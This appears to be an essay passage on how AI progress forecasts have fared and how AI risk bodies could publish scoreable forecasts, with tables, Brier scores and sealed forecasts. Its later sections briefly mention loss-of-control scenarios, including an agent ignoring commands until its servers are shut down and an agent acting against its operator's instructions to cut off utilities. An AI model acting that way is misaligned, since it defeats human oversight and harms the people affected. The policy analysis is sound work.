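In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers. Their median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The forecast looked roughly 29 years ahead and was about 28 years too late. Even with Mullins's generous margin for distant dates, it would have counted as accurate only if the result had come no earlier than about 2045.

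The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which has answered regular surveys since 2025, came closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to the panel's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025, about a year before it happened. If they thought the chance was the same each year until it happened, 60% by 2040 implies about 6% in the first year. They were right that it would probably happen, but most of them would have been very surprised that it happened so soon.

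Later evidence seems to have changed few minds. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem that year at only 5%. By then AI systems had settled a string of lesser open questions. Todd had put the chance at 7% for the period to December 2027, partly in the belief that solving hard problems with known answers was quite different from having new ideas.

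Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, graded many other forecasts in October 2026. Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and was more bullish than most of the panel. The actual score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

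Todd found that leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Events they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen in six to 18 months. They still did better than independent forecasters, despite an obvious motive to exaggerate. Company leaders also see unreleased models and decide what to build next, an advantage similar to Bell's with the telephone.

Grading forecasts just after a run of surprises may give the surprises too much weight. Three of Todd's own five formal forecasts fell within the stated range and two predicted much too slow progress, which is a less one-sided record than the headline suggests. But the errors were in the same direction as those in the 2022 tournament and Steinhardt's contest, whose organisers chose the questions beforehand.

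Informal predictions are easier to revise after the event than dated, written ones. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that AI solving Millennium problems was a sign to panic. He complains that many people now say nobody ever doubted it, and name a new feat that would really change their minds.

### Whether the older patterns recur

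The 2022 tournament compares measured trends with opinion better than Mullins's data does, because it tested the trend rule and the people on the same questions. But the trend rule's advantage was measured across all 38 questions, only some of which were about AI.

Forecasts based on trends depend on which trend the forecaster chooses. In April 2026, the best model's time horizon, the length of task it could do with 80% success on METR's measure, was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies doubling about every seven months. Kokotajlo and Lifland had recently estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, which gives 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported a model at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before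 the survey closed.

Todd made a similar mistake in early 2025. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old rate and the new one. This was a reasonable hedge, since many bursts of growth fade, but the faster rate continued. The SWE-bench forecasts were too high, because forecasters expected scores to climb rapidly to the top of the scale. Forecasters could not have used trends in test scores to set a date for solving a Millennium problem without assuming how such scores relate to original research. Trends in AI seem most useful for predicting the next value of the quantity being measured, as they were for computing in the 1960s.

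Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly, because forecasting methods that work well elsewhere have underestimated it each year. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they have also underestimated AI. Some specialists Alexander consulted do not think AI is especially hard to forecast. The results are also less uniform than "anomaly" suggests, since some one-year benchmark forecasts for 2025 were too high and others too low.

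The older record suggests that people overestimate how quickly a technology will spread, but recent AI forecasts fit this pattern only in part. According to Todd, most forecasters expected 4% of work tasks to involve help from AI by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. This and the revenue figures mean that forecasters underestimated adoption as well as capability, though revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption because it also depends on prices and on a few heavy users.

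Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in national output or employment by late 2026, and none has appeared. They deserve some credit because AI's abilities grew faster than they had expected, but always predicting no change would have been just as accurate. People who predicted a surge of public concern were wrong. The gap between a technology's arrival and its effects therefore remains, but for AI it mostly reflects abilities arriving earlier than expected.

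### Claims that nobody can score yet

Forecasts of AGI will take years to settle, and some may never have an agreed answer. The institute's panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does arrive. The organisers avoided some disputes by asking when most of the panel's members would agree that AGI exists, under a stated definition. The question can therefore be resolved, but it is partly a forecast of the panel's future opinions.

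Estimates of extinction risk are harder still to check. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. If such an estimate is too low, nobody may be left to correct it. Humanity's survival would not show that a 10% estimate was too high, because survival is also the most likely result under that estimate.

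The first few years after a long-range forecast of AI extinction provide almost no evidence of its accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. If the risk were spread evenly over the period, the chance of surviving to 2026 would be 99.8% on the specialists' figure and 99.98% on the superforecasters', so survival to date hardly favours one over the other. Most people who worry about AI also expect the danger to come later, which makes early years without a catastrophe even less informative.

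### Short-term accuracy as a guide to long-term accuracy

Nobody can score the long-term estimates, so it would be useful to know whether people who forecast well over two or three years also forecast well over decades. One aim of the 2022 tournament was to look for a link between short-term accuracy and long-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' scores on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

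The more and less accurate forecasters held similar views about the distant future, so a reader can't settle the dispute by siding with those who have the better record. This doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for long-term forecasting, because nobody knows which long-term estimates are right. The test was also fairly weak. The groups of participants differed little in accuracy, which makes a correlation harder to detect, and skill at forecasting hydrogen prices may have little to do with judgement about AI.

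The 2025 survey had a similar result. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others but were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, if one of them thinks the benchmarks measure little of what matters.

The next group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI specialists 9%. The results will test forecasts made eight years ahead, but the estimates for 2100 extend 70 years further.

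## How AI risk bodies can state forecasts that can be checked

AI risk bodies, unlike the organisers of forecasting tournaments, write for ministers and officials, and their reports mix forecasts with warnings, reviews of evidence and accounts of past trends. Anyone checking one of these reports in 2030 will first have to work out which sentences are forecasts, as Mullins's team did with documents from the 1960s.

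### What the bodies publish now

The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, has a section on what AI may be able to do by 2030. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July. In September it released its first thematic brief, a short study of one subject, prompted by an incident involving AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), sets out the brief's findings. Britain's AI Security Institute mostly reports its own test results, as in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

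The table shows which of four elements each of eight statements from these bodies contains.

| Source | Statement | Date | Measure | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | AI could complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 | Yes | Yes | No | The trend continues |
| Bengio and colleagues | AI will score 55% on certain FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030 | Yes | Yes | 50% | None |
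| Bengio and colleagues | AI progress could stall, slow, continue or accelerate by 2030 | Yes | Partly | No | A different path for each |
| UN panel, July | AI agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks | No | Partly | No | The rate of improvement continues |
| UN panel, July | AI will add about 1.2% a year to American productivity | 2030 | Unclear | Median | None, but a second figure assumes rapid progress |
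| UN panel, July | Poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | No | No | No | None |
| UN panel, September | Severe loss of control over AI: no prediction either way | No | No | No | None |
| AI Security Institute | The length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every eight months | Past only | Yes | No | None |

Only the FrontierMath forecast is nearly ready to score. Experts in a Forecasting Research Institute study gave those scores an even chance on undergraduate-level problems. In July the UN panel reported that the best score in 2026 was already 88%, on a set that includes harder problems. Because the forecast was specific, officials could see within five months of its publication that it was much too cautious.

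The forecast about task length looks just as precise but is harder to score. Late in 2025, AI could complete tasks that take people about 30 minutes, with 80% success, and this length had been doubling every seven months. Extending the trend gives 1.8 hours at the start of 2027 and 5.9 hours at the end, so the forecast depends on which date "by 2027" means. For 2030, the trend gives eight working days at the start of the year and 26 at the end.

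Making the forecast conditional on the trend continuing causes more trouble, because it reduces the forecast to arithmetic. METR reported a model at 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, when the seven-month trend would have given less than an hour. AI had arguably reached "several hours" early, but progress had sped up and broken the old trend, so strictly speaking the forecast is untested.

The four scenarios for 2030 came from work with the OECD. They range from a halt in progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, and Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible. Planners can use them to test whether a policy would work in very different futures. But the set covers nearly everything that could happen, so it can hardly be wrong, and a minister can't use it to decide how much to spend on preparing for each future.

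The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could easily have replaced "soon" with dates, because it gives a doubling time of four to seven months. METR's figure for May is 3.7 doublings short of a 40-hour week of work, so AI would reach that level in August 2027 at the faster rate and July 2028 at the slower one. The panel also lists possible short-term, medium-term and long-term developments without saying how many years each term covers. Self-improving agents are on the long-term list, but Le Poidevin reported this possibility as a prediction, writing in a news story that the panel "foresees" self-improving AI.

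The productivity forecast has a date and a number, but the panel describes the number in two ways. In the main text, it describes 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. In a footnote, it describes the same figure as total factor productivity growth from all causes. Someone checking the forecast could look up the overall growth rate in official statistics, but would need an economic model to estimate AI's share, and that estimate would probably be disputed.

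The panel's claims about disaster are the least informative. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and chairs the other report, as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That statement is true whether the chance of such harm is one in two or one in a million.

The September brief is more careful. It does not predict severe loss of control, and it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This is sound because an event that nobody can predict may still be likely. But someone who puts the chance of severe loss of control at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both agree with the brief's wording. A minister who reads it therefore learns little more than Mathews did in 1976, when an official told him that the probability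 of a pandemic was "unknown".

Some official publications on AI include probabilities. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) cites a judgement by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that there is a 95% to 100% probability that AI will make cybercrime more effective by 2027. The judgement includes no measure of effectiveness, so almost any improvement would make it true, and adding a probability does not make a forecast of a nearly certain event informative.

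### Words for probabilities

Many official bodies use words such as "likely" as a compromise between a number and nothing. The IPCC has the best-known scale for them.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. Readers' answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. For example, they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than it was meant to. Giving them the IPCC's table of the probability range for each term did not solve the problem. Printing the range beside the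 word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", helped more. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), a later study by Budescu and colleagues, found the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages.

People who write a report together may also disagree about what its words mean without noticing. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recalled a 1951 intelligence estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

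Official scales also define the same words differently. Bengio and colleagues write that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". "Likely" means at least 66% on the IPCC's scale, but 55% to 75% on the scale British intelligence analysts use, where an 80% chance is "highly likely". A British official who reads both kinds of report has to remember which scale applies.

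Wide ranges also make forecasts harder to score. Suppose a panel calls 30 events "likely", which means a probability of 66–100% on the IPCC's scale. The panel was overconfident if only 15 happen, but its forecasts count as accurate whether 22 or all 30 happen. A panel whose "likely" events always happen is withholding useful information. Words with stated ranges are better than words alone, but a single probability for each event is better than either.

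The IPCC has a second scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, for the strength of the evidence and the agreement among experts. It normally gives a likelihood only when confidence is high. AI risk bodies should not copy this practice, because the evidence about the most serious risks is weak and they would give no probabilities where officials need them most. They could instead give a wide probability range and state that the evidence for it is poor.

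### Writing the forecast

A report should use separate sentences to say whether a technology will arrive, when it will arrive, what effects it will have and whether it will cause a disaster. Predictions of effects have a worse record than predictions of technical change, and combining the two makes the weaker claim look as sound as the stronger one. Separate claims also show readers which step the panel doubts. Suppose a panel gives a 60% chance that by 2029 an AI agent will be able to attack a power grid unaided, a 10% chance that somebody will use one for this if it can, and a 20% chance that such an attack would black out a region. Multiplying these gives a 1.2% chance of a regional blackout caused this way. A reader told only that "AI could cause blackouts" can't tell which of the three steps the panel thinks is unlikely.

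A forecast should start from a measured trend where one exists. The simple trend rule did better than the individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, and people who departed from the trend in AI often guessed too low. But the choice of trend matters, since the two dates for week-long tasks are 11 months apart. A body should publish both dates and explain why it prefers one or a date in between.

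A body that bases a forecast on a trend should also say what would break the trend. Bengio and colleagues name several possible obstacles, including shortages of data and energy and falling returns on investment. They also report that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. They could make the forecast testable by committing, for example, to withdraw it if growth falls below twofold a year. Without such a threshold, forecasters can always blame an obstacle after the trend fails.

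A forecast's condition should be an input observable separately from the outcome, such as a law, a level of spending or an earlier technical advance. Hausfather's team could test climate models fairly because emissions and warming were separate quantities. The forecaster should give the probability of the outcome if the condition holds, the probability of the outcome if it doesn't, and the probability of the condition itself.

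Giving all three numbers also helps readers spot inconsistencies. Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study on whether AI might soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters gave it 8%. The figure rose to 18% on the assumption that AI could beat human researchers on month-long projects. If the 18% came from the superforecasters, they must have thought the assumption at most about 44% likely, since 18% of 44% is 8%. This is only a rough check, because medians need not fit together exactly. Readers would not need to infer this limit if the probability of the assumption were published too.

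A forecast of a quantity needs a range as well as a central figure. The FrontierMath forecast gave only the median, so readers can tell that the experts' estimate was too low but not how overconfident they were. If their 90th percentile for 2026 was 60%, they were badly overconfident, but if it was 90%, they had allowed for what happened. Experts' ranges for energy costs were usually too narrow, and an AI risk body can learn whether it makes the same mistake only if it publishes ranges.

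Forecasts should also show how much panel members disagree. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its members broadly agree with its findings but need not endorse every point. This lets 40 people sign one document, but readers can't tell whether two members or 18 rejected a sentence. For each forecast, the panel could print how many members gave each range of answers, along with the best argument for the answers at each end of the range. RAND's Delphi report and Japan's surveys lost useful information by reducing experts' views to a median. Reporting two groups separately takes little space, as the 20% and 8% in the pilot study show.

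### Fixing how the forecast will be settled

A resolution criterion needs an exact date, a named source for the result and a rule for what happens if the source disappears, as OpenAI's rating for persuasion did. A company may also be able to control the result of a forecast that depends on its own figures. The UN panel warns that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

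AI models may have memorised the answers to public benchmarks, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers sometimes optimise their models for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real work. If an official body announces that a certain score matters, developers have another reason to do this. The forecast's criterion should therefore use a test whose questions are private. The test should also be hard enough that the best models won't reach the maximum score before the deadline.

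Risk bodies need to define their terms with the same care. The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The UN panel's September brief defines it as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. If an agent ignored commands for two days until engineers shut down its servers, that would count under the UN panel's definition but probably not under the report's. The two bodies could therefore give different probabilities for "loss of control by 2030" without disagreeing.

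### After publication

Forecasts about AI go out of date within months. Bengio and colleagues concluded that one report a year was too slow and issued an update in October 2025, the first of two according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025). The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans thematic briefs between its annual reports, the next of which will inform a meeting in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* web page.

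A body that revises its forecasts often can correct one just before the deadline and claim success. Scorers can prevent this by keeping every version and weighting each one's score by how long it stood. Suppose a body gives an event a 20% chance for nine months and 90% for the last three, and the event happens. The last forecast has a Brier score of 0.01, but the average over the year is 0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.01, or about 0.48, where lower is better. The average is the fairer score because readers had the less accurate forecast for most of the year.

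Each new edition should also list important developments that the last one missed. The 2026 International AI Safety Report comes close, with a page of key developments since the 2025 edition, but it does not separate the expected ones from the surprises. Bengio and colleagues also write in the report that events have been largely consistent with the rapid progress described in 2025. That may be true, but they give no count, and a body that assesses itself in one sentence will rarely find that it failed. It would be better for outsiders to choose the list, using a threshold fixed in advance. For example, the list might include any AI capability that led at least three governments to issue an emergency warning. Only a list of this kind would have shown that Ogburn's committee had missed penicillin.

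Finally, the body should publish its scores on a fixed schedule, alongside the scores of a simple rule such as extending the trend. The EIA has done much of this for years and is still the standard source. Published scores are most useful to readers who have to choose between two bodies that disagree.

### One sentence rewritten

Official reports often contain sentences like this invented one: "AI agents will soon be able to take over long software projects, which may reduce demand for programmers and could lead to serious accidents." A panel writing in July 2026 could have replaced it with the following forecasts, whose probabilities are also invented.

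1. By 31 December 2027, METR will report that an AI model can complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 40 hours. Probability: 60%. If METR stops publishing this measure, the AI Security Institute's closest equivalent will decide, and if there is none, the forecast is void.
2. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate of the number of software developers in May 2029 will be at least 10% below its estimate for May 2026. Probability: 30% if the first forecast comes true, and 10% if it doesn't.
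3. By 31 December 2028, a national government will state publicly that an AI agent, acting against its operator's instructions, cut off electricity or water to at least 100,000 people for a day. Probability: 2%.

The deadline in the first forecast falls between the dates that the two doubling times give, so a 60% probability gives the faster trend more weight without assuming it will continue. The second forecast is about employment, which statisticians measure, because they can't measure how many jobs AI destroyed. The third specifies who must say what for it to count as correct, because people will argue about whether AI caused an accident.

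The next table shows how they would score in two imaginary futures. In the first, METR reports 46 hours in October 2027, and the number of developers falls by 4%. In the second, METR's highest figure by the deadline is 25 hours, and the number of developers falls by 12%. No accident of the kind described happens in either.

| Forecast | First future | Squared gap | Second future | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
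| 40-hour tasks (60%) | Happened | 0.16 | Did not happen | 0.36 |
| Fewer developers (30% or 10%) | Did not happen, at 30% | 0.09 | Happened, at 10% | 0.81 |
| Accident (2%) | Did not happen | 0.0004 | Did not happen | 0.0004 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.083** | | **0.390** |

Forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25, so the panel did well in the first future and badly in the second. The individual scores are more useful than the average because they show that, in the second future, the panel was moderately wrong about the technology and very wrong about jobs. This is perhaps because employers hired fewer people even without week-long AI autonomy, or because of a recession. The original sentence would have seemed correct in both futures.

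As is usual with rare disasters, the accident forecast barely affects either score, and would barely have done so at 0.1% or 5%. The panel could add a forecast of smaller incidents, much as American nuclear analysts came to study near misses. The UN panel notes that providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents, and these reports should eventually provide the data to check such a forecast. A body that is consistently wrong about small incidents has probably misjudged the large ones too, though being right about small incidents doesn't show that it is right about large ones.

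### Objections to published probabilities

Describing a risk in words instead of numbers does not make its probability any better known. Many scientists think that giving a number such as 2% implies knowledge that nobody has. Nobody can tell 2% from 3% for an event that has never happened, and a reader may forget the caveats and remember the figure. But a minister who reads "unlikely" still has to decide how much to spend, and will guess a probability, perhaps badly. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" covers both 5% and 0.05%, and the expected harm from the same event is 100 times greater at 5%.

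Precise probabilities also seem to contain information that broad categories lose. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) examined nearly 900,000 forecasts from a tournament on world politics. Rounding them to a few categories, like those intelligence agencies use, made them less accurate, and the best forecasters' accuracy fell the most. However, most of the questions were resolved within about a year, so the study supports precise forecasts of next year's AI test scores better than precise estimates of extinction risk by 2100. For extinction risk, a range such as "between 0.1% and 10%" is a reasonable forecast, because it excludes some common opinions and shows readers how little the experts know.

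Political pressure is a more serious worry, since an official who dislikes a 10% estimate can ask for 5%. But officials and panel members can press for changes in wording too. The Millennium Project (2026), a futures research group, quotes Bengio's account of resistance within the UN panel to "more hypothetical" risks. He expected the report to mention deception by AI but not loss of control as a plausible result. The July report did discuss loss of control despite this resistance, but outsiders could not have noticed if the panel had left it out.

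Numerical forecasts make that sort of interference easier to detect. Each expert can submit a forecast privately before drafting starts, and an outside body can hold the originals and publish the distribution. Anyone who wants to lower the result must then persuade many people to change their answers or overrule them openly. Rules like these don't help when a body stops publishing its research, as CAISSI did.

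Forecasts can also change what they predict, so a warning that governments act on may later look exaggerated. Conditional forecasts partly address this problem. A panel might give a 20% chance of a major AI-assisted attack if governments keep their present rules and 8% if they require certain safeguards. The difference is not necessarily the effect of the safeguards, because governments may be more likely to adopt them when the danger is growing.

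A forecast of rapid progress could encourage companies or countries to race, as promises about earlier technologies did. The panel can't prevent this by being vague, because AI companies publish their own predictions and investors will use those. But it could reasonably leave out details that would help an attacker, such as which safeguard it expects to fail first.

A testing institute may have confidential evidence about unreleased models or unrepaired weaknesses. It can still commit to a forecast by using a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. The institute publishes the string today and the forecast in two years, and anyone can check that they match. It should first add random characters to the text so that outsiders can't discover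 a short forecast by trying likely wordings.

Sealing a forecast proves only that the institute wrote it when it says it did. An institute with 50 sealed forecasts could reveal only the ten best, so it needs to announce how many it has sealed and the date it will open each one. The public can't use a sealed forecast until it is opened, but officials with security clearance can use it immediately. A parliamentary committee could check the scores of any forecasts that must stay secret.

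The last objection, that governments will never agree on a probability, applies to the IPCC, whose member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. But the two international AI panels don't need government approval. The International AI Safety Report's writers have full discretion over its content, and the UN panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. If governments gain a veto over a future AI report, they could approve the questions and the rules for resolving them, and leave the answers to the experts. OTA's board similarly released studies without endorsing their conclusions. Governments would still argue over the questions, but they would do so before anyone knew whom the answers would embarrass.

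### Testing institutes and international panels

A testing institute is best suited to making many short-range forecasts of things it measures itself. Before testing a new model, its staff could record the scores they expect, with ranges, and compare them with the results a few weeks later. The AI Security Institute has the trend data to do this for cybersecurity tasks. Such forecasts have clear resolution criteria and need frequent revision, and the institute can seal the sensitive ones. They are also good practice because staff get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do.

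The more forecasts a body makes, the easier it is to check whether its probabilities are accurate. Suppose events that it rates at 80% happen only 60% of the time. If it makes 80 such forecasts in a year, about 48 will come true instead of 64, which is too large a gap to plausibly blame on bad luck. If it makes ten, about six will come true instead of eight, and a perfectly calibrated body would do that badly or worse about 12% of the time. An institute that makes 80 forecasts a year could therefore detect an error of this size within a year, but a panel that makes ten a year would need much longer.

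An institute that tests models knows less about employment, politics or the behaviour of criminals than about models, so it should make few claims about how AI will affect them. It also has a conflict of interest when it forecasts how well its own safeguards will perform, so somebody else should grade those forecasts.

A panel of many governments has members from many countries and disciplines, which makes it a good place to collect ranges of estimates, dissenting views and conditional forecasts about the effects of AI. It can also settle definitions for national institutes to share. Numbers are especially useful to a panel that publishes in several languages, as the UN panel did when it released its executive summary in six, because a translator can copy "70%" but has to find an equivalent for "likely".

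Such a panel could publish perhaps 20 well-chosen forecasts in each annual report, with deadlines from one year to ten, and have an outside group collect the probabilities, as Bengio and colleagues did with the Forecasting Research Institute. It shouldn't try to track monthly progress, and it will never have enough forecasts of disasters to check its calibration on them. For measured trends, it can use the institutes' forecasts. The AI Security Institute already supplies part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, so adding the institute's forecasts and their scores to the next edition would take little extra work.
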